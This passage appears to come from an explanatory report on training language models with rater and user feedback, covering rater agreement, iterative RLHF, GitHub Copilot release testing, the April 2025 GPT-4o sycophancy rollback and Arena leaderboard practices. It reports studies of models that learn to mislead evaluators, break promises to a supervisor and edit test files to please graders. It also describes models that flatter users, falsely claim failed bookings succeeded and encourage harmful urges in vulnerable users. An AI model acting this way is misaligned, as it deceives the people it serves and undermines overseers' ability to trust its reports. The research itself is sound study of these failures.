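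Researchers and hired raters agreed more in the 2020 project than in the 2019 one, even after allowing for guessing. In the 2019 project, researchers agreed with each other on 61% of Reddit comparisons and with the raters on between 38% and 46% (the paper's text and its appendix differ). In the 2020 project, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with raters 77% of the time. Guessing would produce 25% agreement in the first project, where people chose among four summaries, and 50% in the second, where they chose between two. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 100, agreement among researchers was nearly the same in both projects, at 48 and 46. Agreement between researchers and raters was between 17 and 28 in the first project and 54 in the second. The 77% comes from one subset of the data, and the estimate for the whole training set is nearer 73%,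 but that is still a large improvement.

The summaries improved too. Raters preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on this feedback, to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. The new project also used larger models and a better training algorithm than the old one, so its results don't isolate the effect of the closer supervision.

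Stiennon and colleagues also found that taking the majority view of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This required three labels instead of one, though, and they usually preferred to spend the money on new comparisons. Adding comparisons also had diminishing returns, and doubling the number made the reward model only about 1.1 percentage points more accurate. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with others didn't help.

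Developers can tolerate a good deal of random disagreement among raters because it averages out over thousands of comparisons. A shortcut that many raters share does not average out, and collecting more labels from the same people only trains the reward model to follow it more reliably. Favoring longer summaries seems to have been one such shortcut. Stiennon and colleagues had raters make small edits that improved a summary. When an edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the largest reward model tested scored it higher only 63% of the time.

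### Whose preferences the model learns

OpenAI screened the roughly 40 contractors it hired for InstructGPT. Candidates had to recognise sensitive text, rank answers much as the researchers did, and write good replies to delicate requests. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

These contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To find out whether the model had only learned their personal tastes, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had not been screened and had supplied no training data. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built from, about as strongly as the first. The researchers also divided the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy,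 compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

This is good evidence that one set of hired raters can stand in for another. It provides little evidence about whether either set can stand in for users, since both groups came from the same vendors and worked for the same client. Meta has since argued that hired raters do not represent the people who use its products.

About 80% of the prompts that InstructGPT's raters saw came from OpenAI's customers, as did all the prompts in the final reinforcement learning stage. But these were early customers from a waiting list that OpenAI had started with its own employees, and over 96% of the data was in English. Many requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which earlier public datasets had neglected. Raters preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time to a version of GPT-3 trained on one of those datasets, so drawing the prompts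 from real use probably mattered a lot.

The instructions given to raters also affected the model's behaviour, sometimes in ways OpenAI hadn't intended. InstructGPT tended to hedge. For example, when someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had asked raters to reward humility about uncertain claims. They also changed the raters' priorities partway through, from helpfulness when labelling training data to truthfulness and harmlessness when evaluating the finished model. A company that relies on a thumbs-up button can't make such a change, because each user decides what the button means.

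### Repeated rounds

By 2022, developers were repeating the batch method in a cycle, using each newly trained model to generate the answers for the next round of comparisons. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, explains that this helps because the first reward model learns from an early policy's mediocre answers. That makes it least reliable on very good answers, which it has to tell apart later. The survey also calls the procedure expensive and slow.

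Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the cycle to an early Anthropic assistant. They trained a new model in each round instead of continuing from the last one, a choice that Wolf and colleagues later found safer in simulations. They also gave raters several versions at once, so that the raters had a wider range of answers to compare.

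Raters found the resulting model more helpful than one trained on a fixed dataset, but it also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The researchers compared two further runs to isolate the effect of the data, and raters again favoured the policy whose training mixture included comparisons from later rounds. The second comparison is probably better evidence for fresh labels than the GPT-2 result, although it comes from a single pair of runs.

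Meta worked on a much larger scale. It collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, an average of over 70,000 a week, according to *Llama 2* (2023), its report on the chat models of that name. The batches grew as Meta hired more raters and existing raters became faster.

As the models improved, however, the raters' job became harder. The share of pairs in which one answer was "significantly better" fell, and the share that raters called nearly equal or couldn't decide on rose sharply. Establishing a close preference of 55 to 45 takes more than 20 times as many votes as establishing one of 73 to 27. Repeated collection keeps the data current, but each label tends to carry less information than in the previous round.

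For the next generation, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds of training, each with new comparisons. Meta paired answers from two different models, partly to get more variety, and raters sometimes rewrote the better answer to improve it. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO.

Shorter rounds should help more, but they mean training new models more often. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) avoids training from scratch by adjusting the existing reward model and policy as each set of choices arrives. This makes very frequent updates more practical, but they leave a company less time to spot careless raters, a problem the method doesn't solve.

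### When raters approve wrong answers

The experiments so far mostly measured success by raters' approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose tasks with known right answers so they could check whether approval and correctness rose together.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The researchers hired 35 people from the freelancing site Upwork to judge the reading answers and ten computing or electronics students to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, which they could run on their own test cases. A correct judgment earned them $3 instead of $1.50 on a reading question and up to $9 on a program.

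Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, using a different reward model for each. One reward model had learned from earlier evaluators who worked without a time limit. The other had learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter prompts and choose between two models' answers. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people usually wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This imitated human evaluation fairly well. Its correlation with people's judgments was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one person's judgments and another's.

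| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier evaluators | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena visitors | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. After RLHF, the model's arguments led people to accept about two-thirds of these wrong answers on the reading questions, more than the half they would have accepted by guessing.

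Most evaluators individually got worse at judging the models' output, and lack of effort doesn't explain the decline. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators had to depend on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed all of them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

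On the reading task, the acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 24 points whether the reward came from paid evaluators with unlimited time or from volunteers judging answers to their own questions. This is reason to doubt that moving from raters to users would fix the problem by itself. Giving evaluators more time might help, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits, the evaluators' skill or the size of the models, which had only 7 billion weights. They warn that developers who spot-check a model can miss these errors for the same reasons as the evaluators.

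### Replacing part of the labour

A million careful judgments would cost between $1.5 million and $3 million at the rates Wen and colleagues paid for reading questions, not including any data vendor's fee. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook, Lambert estimates that a fairly small six-week contract costs about $500,000, and thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never went into a final model. Buyers who need specialists in mathematics or programming have to book them weeks ahead.

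Developers have responded by using people more selectively. According to Lambert, as of 2026, human work outside preference labelling goes mainly into writing prompts and into tasks at the edge of what models can do. AI systems provide some of the comparisons, though the leading companies do not publish what share. Many newer teams skip human comparisons and rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models.

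*RLTHF* (2025) proposes dividing the labelling so that people handle only the examples that are hard to judge. Its experiments used two public datasets of human preferences, one for chatbot answers and one for Reddit summaries. The researchers thought that many of the existing labels were wrong, so they first trained a reward model on all of them. They then reversed the labels that conflicted with its predictions, which were 25% of the chatbot labels and 20% of the summary labels. Models trained on the revised labels improved more than models trained on the originals.

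That suggests a lot of paid labelling is simply mistaken, but the reward model may instead have learned a bias that most raters shared. If most had preferred longer answers regardless of quality, for example, the model would have changed the labels of the minority who had judged properly. The revised labels would be more consistent and easier to learn from, but no more accurate. RLTHF's later experiments can't rule this out because they treated the revised labels as correct.

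Developers can also apply automatic scores as early as pretraining, as Korbak and colleagues did, but their experiments provide no evidence of how well hired raters judge.

When a program replaces a human rater, the model has to satisfy the program instead. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to serve their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, when its preferences conflict with those of users or developers. Ordinary behaviour can't show whether they do, because a model trying to satisfy the grader and one trying to help the user act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour.

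Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about which coding styles the grader and users preferred. They trained each copy on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and company style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one harmless style and users preferred the alternative. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. If both copies used the style they believed the grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'. An earlier version of the test had described only one party's preference, and it failed because models assumed that the other parties would want the same thing.

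They applied the test to four checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3, all without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional European law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, behaviour changed much less. The trend was strong on some tests and weak or uncertain on others.

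The honesty results are more striking. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
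|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of these documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed because it believed that the grader cared about honesty, even though, according to the same documents, the company's leaders did not.

These results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and training on thousands of false documents could have side effects. The grader was also automated. A model trained on hired raters' comparisons might learn to distinguish the rater's approval from the user's interests in the same way, but the experiment doesn't test that. With live ratings, the user is also the grader, which removes the conflict between the two, but what earns a good rating now can still conflict with what the user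 would want on reflection.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks with a grader that was easy to cheat. Both models had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. On short tasks, this training increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them. A developer who replaces raters with an automatic grader saves on labelling, but has to make sure the grader is hard to cheat.

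## Case reports of testing before release

A company can test a candidate version without paid raters by having its employees use it for their own work and then trying it on a small share of users. Outsiders know about this kind of testing mostly from companies' accounts of single products and from journalists' interviews with the people involved. These sources show how a company reached a decision, which experiments rarely do, but they have no control group.

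### GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions

Since February 2025, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot has included next edit suggestions, a feature that predicts the next change a programmer will want to make, such as correcting a typo or updating a line that an earlier edit has made wrong. The programmer can accept the suggestion, ignore it or hide it. The feature runs many times a minute. GitHub found that large general-purpose models were too slow for it and small ones gave poor suggestions, so it trained its own model.

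The first training data were edits from internal pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for colleagues to review. In practice, the resulting model did worse than a general model with no special training. It rarely suggested changes to unfinished code or the line someone was typing, and it often suggested nothing.

GitHub attributes the problem to the pull request data, which contains the finished change but not the order in which the programmer made it or any abandoned attempts. The data also has almost no examples of moments when the model should suggest nothing. The lack of those examples should, if anything, have led the model to make suggestions too often, so the lack of half-finished code was probably the bigger problem.

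GitHub then recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers. A model trained to imitate these sessions was the first to beat the general models, and a small, carefully selected set of edits worked better than a larger, less selective one. The volunteers provided demonstrations, not ratings. OpenAI's contractors also provided demonstrations for InstructGPT, but the volunteers' came from their ordinary work.

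According to GitHub, training a model to imitate programmers' edits teaches it what good edits look like but not bad ones, and it can't use code for which GitHub doesn't know the programmer's next edit. GitHub used reinforcement learning to get around both limits. The model proposes edits to a much wider range of code, and a large reasoning model grades them against written criteria, including how easy the change is to read on screen. GitHub's staff no longer have to judge every suggestion, but they regularly look through the outputs for new kinds of unhelpful edit and revise the criteria.

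GitHub trains dozens of candidates a month and has three checks for them:

1. In offline tests, each candidate works through a fixed set of cases chosen to cover particular situations.
2. Engineers at GitHub and Microsoft use the candidate in their daily work and report what they think of it. Software companies call this "dogfooding".
3. The most promising candidates handle a small percentage of real requests in an A/B test. GitHub compares how often programmers accept or hide the suggestions, and how long they wait for them.

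A bad candidate model does more harm at each later stage of testing. It does almost none in an offline test, but it annoys colleagues in daily use and customers in an A/B test.

Three releases passed all of these tests in 2025. GitHub published the changes in each A/B test relative to the model then in use, but not the underlying rates. The last column below is the product of the first two, assuming that the percentages are relative changes and that the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept.

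| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Total accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The April model made more suggestions, and programmers accepted a larger share of them. Developers then complained that there were too many, so GitHub made the May model offer suggestions less often. Programmers accepted as many suggestions as before with about a fifth fewer interruptions, so the acceptance rate rose by 23%. The November release had the largest rise in acceptance rate of the three, but programmers accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total.

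That may still have been a good trade-off, because unwanted suggestions break people's concentration and the November model was also faster. But someone has to decide how many interruptions one useful suggestion is worth, because an A/B test can't settle that. A team that cared mainly about the amount of help would have ranked the three releases in the wrong order if it had looked only at the acceptance rate.

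Between the May and November releases, GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates and shipped none, because none was good enough to replace the May model. With that many candidates, one could pass by luck. If a candidate no better than the current model has a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one of thirty such candidates passes is 79%. GitHub doesn't report how many of the candidates reached an A/B test, or how many users each test involved. The November differences are probably too large to be luck, but nobody outside the company can check without those numbers.

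GitHub had already learned to distrust the acceptance rate from an older feature that completes code at the cursor. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. During reinforcement learning, an early version instead padded its completions with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones. Before relying on A/B tests, GitHub also had internal developers and outside partners compare models side by side, and experts in particular programming languages review the completions.

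For both features, GitHub describes using live users' acceptances to check releases, not to train the models. Users influenced training through complaints. When people said that next edit suggestions came too often, GitHub added more training examples in which the right response was to leave the code alone. Somebody had to read those complaints and decide that they were justified, which is slow but lets the company reject a bad idea. GitHub needed that chance because other developers were asking for a more assertive model. Cursor, by contrast, trains its competing Tab model directly on whether people accept its suggestions.

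### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The three checks seem to have given roughly similar results at GitHub, but their results differed at OpenAI in April 2025. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had been updating the model's personality and helpfulness every few months.

OpenAI ran offline evaluations, hands-on "vibe checks" by model designers, safety evaluations and small A/B tests on its candidate models. Only some of these tests, including the safety evaluations, could stop a release. The safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. For its most advanced models, OpenAI also tested for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It used tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models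 discouraged it and employees had been discussing the risk for some time.

The fullest account of how OpenAI chose the update is a New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

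Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off. It prolonged conversations and praised people extravagantly. OpenAI wrote a week after the launch that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the problem and the company gave their warning too little weight.

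Both accounts agree about the decision. OpenAI had good offline results, good A/B results and uneasy testers, and it launched because users had liked the model. The next few days went as follows:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the rollout, and completed it on Friday. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.
- **The weekend:** Users complained that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. One asked, as a joke, about opening a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.
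- **Late on Sunday 27 April:** OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The previous version, a late March update called GG, had a milder form of the same fault. Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

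### User reactions as a training signal

OpenAI used thumbs ratings as an extra reward in training HH. It thought they were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early view was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

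Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The combined result could be explained by their effects simply adding up. Suppose the original rewards score a candid answer 0.30 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.12. Any one change leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.18, but all three together put it behind by 0.06. Testing changes separately can therefore miss an effect that appears only when they are combined.

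OpenAI had also trained on other user reactions before the thumbs. A Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes a method called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but daily use of ChatGPT rose, which one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Engineers kept using the method in later updates, although some colleagues had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

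This history makes it harder to say how much difference the thumbs reward made in April, because HH started from a recipe that user preferences had already shaped. That earlier influence would also help explain why GG was sycophantic. Switching from thumbs to paired choices would not have solved the problem, since people who enjoy praise can also choose the more flattering of two answers.

### User reactions as a release check

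The A/B test measured whether people liked HH and came back to it, and they did. But OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy in the test, so a larger sample would only have measured liking and return use more precisely. High approval was also to be expected, because the training had rewarded user approval.

OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That makes sense if people soon tire of flattery. But the rate at which people returned, a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, also favoured HH. In March, Altman and other executives had received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Such users might rate the product highly for months.

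Live users exposed the problem within about two days of the full release by writing about what was wrong and sharing examples. A company can learn things from written complaints that an average of ratings doesn't show. But the people who objected loudly on social media may have had different tastes from those who quietly approved, so a company that obeyed the loudest users could be following another unrepresentative group.

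The model designers saw fewer conversations than the A/B test covered, but they had OpenAI's guidelines in mind, were comparing the candidate with earlier versions, and could object to things nobody had built a metric for. They were probably also harder to flatter, because they were assessing the model rather than seeking advice on their own business ideas.

### Why the cause remains uncertain

To measure how much the thumbs reward contributed, OpenAI would have to train the update once with the reward and once without it, keeping everything else the same, and it has published no such test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams investigating HH concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This conclusion is more definite than OpenAI's published explanation and comes from people who could inspect the training, but readers can't see the evidence behind it.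 Meta later ran a live experiment that varied only the weight on user reactions, which is much better evidence about cause.

This case doesn't show that a company should block every release its testers dislike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 of every 20 updates are bad, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. They will then object to about seven updates, of which fewer than two are bad, so blocking all seven would mostly block good ones. Whether OpenAI's decision was unreasonable at the time depends on how often its testers had been wrong before, and OpenAI hasn't said. Outsiders hear mainly about the warnings that came true, because nobody writes a post-mortem when testers object and the launch goes well.

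The harm is similarly hard to attribute. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are serious evidence about ChatGPT in 2025, but they arose over months and involved several versions, while HH, the April release, was in general use for only a few days. OpenAI and others also argue that nobody yet knows how much the chatbot contributed to the crises. An evaluation of HH alone has to rest mainly on its outputs, which were plainly sycophantic.

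### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, hallucination and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates, and in some cases add an opt-in "alpha" phase before release.

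OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, reports an offline sycophancy test using conversations resembling real ones. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of the GPT-5 model's responses from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

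This is a much better use of an A/B test than the one in April. Users contributed realistic conversations, but OpenAI no longer relied on their approval to judge whether the answers were sycophantic. Sampling responses at random also avoided the bias from some people pressing feedback buttons more than others. However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the same grader produced the test results, they could overstate the improvement, as high user ratings did for HH.

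Many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The *Journal* reported that in December Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep these signals from becoming too powerful and balanced them against expert review and other tests, but it didn't publish the weight it gave to each.

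OpenAI was already using user behaviour to train another part of the system, GPT-5's router, which sent each question to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons at length. The router was trained continuously on measured correctness and on signals such as when people switched models and which responses they preferred. A router can't teach a model to flatter anyone, because it only chooses between existing models, but it could learn to send people to whichever one they find more pleasant.

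OpenAI's published tests then shifted towards more specific dangers. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 after working with more than 170 mental health experts, and published new safety results with the update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports tests in which simulated users hold long conversations about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance on the chatbot. These tests cover harms that the April review could not detect. However, the contents of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August release, include no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy without publishing the results.

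Offline and live results for that August release also disagreed about self-harm. In the simulated self-harm conversations, 96.7% of the previous model's messages complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 90.1% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that didn't comply rose from about 3% to 10%. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in its live experiments. It released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy.

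The decision resembles the one in April 2025, but the live evidence was better because OpenAI was looking for the harm itself and not just for approval. The simulated conversations are also deliberately difficult, so their failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. But small live tests are poor at detecting rare harms. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test group of 100,000 people would include about 70 such users. If the share of those 70 who received a bad answer rose from 3% to 10%, the number would rise from about two to seven, which is hard to distinguish from chance. OpenAI doesn't report the size of its experiments, so it isn't clear how reassuring the live result should be.

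The 2026 reports describe another, seemingly less risky use of live feedback. OpenAI collects conversations in which users flagged a factual error, removes identifying details, and gives the same prompts to new models. A grader with web access then checks the answers, so a wrong answer can't pass by pleasing users. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on these prompts than its predecessor. The set will still miss errors that nobody noticed, so OpenAI also tests on prompts from other sources, including medical, legal and financial questions.

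There is less evidence of the opt-in alpha phase. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT agent upgrades powered by new alpha models* describes an "alpha models" menu of experimental agents that some users briefly saw. OpenAI may have been trying out the idea, or it may have shown the menu by accident. The GPT-5.6 preview in 2026 was for selected organisations. According to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, there was no public application or waiting list, and the company restricted access in coordination with the US government. Trusted partners can find many faults, but they differ from the ordinary users who talk to ChatGPT about their lives.

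OpenAI has at least partly kept its promise to communicate more. Its *Model Release Notes* for early 2026 record small changes to how long a model thinks before it answers. OpenAI made one reduction in January after it observed that users preferred faster responses. This accidentally shortened a setting meant for longer thinking, which OpenAI restored in February.

### Public votes on unreleased models

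Developers can also get outside opinions on a candidate model without giving it to their own customers. On Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena, visitors compare two models and learn their names only after voting. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them. Developers can enter unreleased models under code names, so the Arena can serve as a stage between in-house testing and an A/B test.

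Visitors to Arena bring their own questions, as live users do, and they don't work for the developer. But they mostly come to try out models, and a vote on one exchange is weak evidence of the effects of using a chatbot every day. Wen and colleagues also found that training a model with a reward model based on Arena votes can make its wrong answers more convincing.

OpenAI used the site in this way for GPT-4o. Employees told the *Journal* that an anonymous early version, which had shown little improvement on internal capability tests, did far better than expected with Arena visitors. The result encouraged engineers to keep training on user signals. It probably deserved less weight than it got, because OpenAI had trained the model on side-by-side choices by ChatGPT users, and the Arena collects the same kind of choices from a similar public. The visitors were independent of the company, but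 they may well have shared its users' taste for agreeable answers. In his December 2025 memo, Altman still named topping the Arena's ranking as an example of what better use of user signals should achieve.

In April 2025, the same month as OpenAI's failed update, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it second in the Arena's ranking. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which the public couldn't download. The Arena's operators said that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected, and they published more than 2,000 of the comparisons people had voted on. When they tested the version Meta had released, it came 32nd.

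At the end of that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues at Cohere and several universities published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the Arena. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before the Llama 4 release. They argued that developers gain an unfair advantage, partly through luck, if they can test many variants and reveal only the best. This advantage is larger when scores are noisier. If 27 equally good models each have a score with a standard error of 8 points, the highest score will on average be about 16 points above the true value. That corresponds to winning 52% of votes instead of 50%, a small difference that can matter when leading models have similar scores.

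The Arena's operators replied that any developer may test models before release, and that they publish a score only for the model the developer makes public. New votes keep arriving after publication, so a score that was high by luck should drift back down. This is a good answer to the complaint about luck if the developer releases the version it tested. The reply doesn't address the possibility that some variants appeal more to Arena visitors, for example because they are chattier or more flattering. In that case the winner's score is accurate and new votes will confirm it, but the developer has still selected a model for its appeal to those visitors.

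Arena conversations can become training data too. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and measured its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate set of prompts drawn from the Arena. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. The Arena's operators objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't measure how far a model would rise in the public ranking. The gain could also include real improvement at answering the kinds of question people ask there. The researchers would have needed a test scored by neither the judge nor the Arena's visitors to separate that improvement from learning what the judge rates highly.

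## Experiments with simulated users

A company that trains on live ratings often can't tell whether its users are better off when ratings rise. Researchers who use a language model to simulate the user can measure both the ratings and the user's outcome, because they decide what the user needs and know what really happened. They can also repeat a training run with one thing changed, without exposing real people to harmful advice such as encouragement to gamble. The drawback is that the researchers also decide how the simulated user reacts.

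Researchers have simulated users who reward harmful advice, rate before they know the outcome, thank the assistant for failed work, or deliberately give false ratings.

### Users who reward harmful advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chat model that had already had safety training. They repeated the following loop until the ratings stopped rising:

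1. The newest version of the model talks to a batch of simulated users.
2. A second language model, playing the user, rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest count as silence.
4. The model trains on these thumbs with KTO, which accepts single ratings, and the loop starts again.

The researchers themselves chose the thumbs ratings in step 3 because the simulated users were very bad at following instructions to rate only occasionally. Every update used ratings of the current model, so out-of-date feedback can't explain the results.

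| Setting | What the user wants or sees | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Wants approval for a harmful urge, such as drinking, gambling or theft | To encourage the urge and leave out its consequences |
| Booking | Can't see that the booking tool has returned an error | To say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To play down the risks, so that more users tried it |
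| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

Before training, the model rarely behaved harmfully, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion weights, learned it too. The booking result closely resembles Lang and colleagues' hidden installation error example.

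In these first runs, every user rewarded the bad behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for the booking errors, which no user could see, but not for the therapy-style conversations, where many real people would rate honest advice higher. So Williams and colleagues made only some of the users in the therapy-style conversations vulnerable. The model received a short profile of each user, as a chatbot with a memory feature might. The profiles described vulnerable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful urges in those users while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

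The way the researchers selected thumbs-up probably contributed to the effect. If every conversation with a vulnerable user reached the top sixteenth (6.25%), 2% of users would supply about a third of the thumbs-up (2 ÷ 6.25). A real product could have the same problem if vulnerable users who get the answer they want press the button far more often than other people. If everyone were equally likely to press it, the effect should be weaker.

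The model could tell vulnerable users from others even when no profile described them as gullible. In one variant, the profiles differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use that difference. In another, there were no profiles and both groups began with identical messages, so the model had to distinguish them by the rest of the conversation. In that variant, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users.

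A model can learn what works on each kind of live user, but it usually has no information about the hired rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. Williams and colleagues note that this difference shrinks when raters hold the conversations themselves, because what they write gives the model information about them.

Tests that average over many prompts can easily miss behaviour aimed at a few people. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users in training had been vulnerable, there was no difference in scores.

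### Defences that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix existing safety data into every round of training. In the therapy-style setting, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

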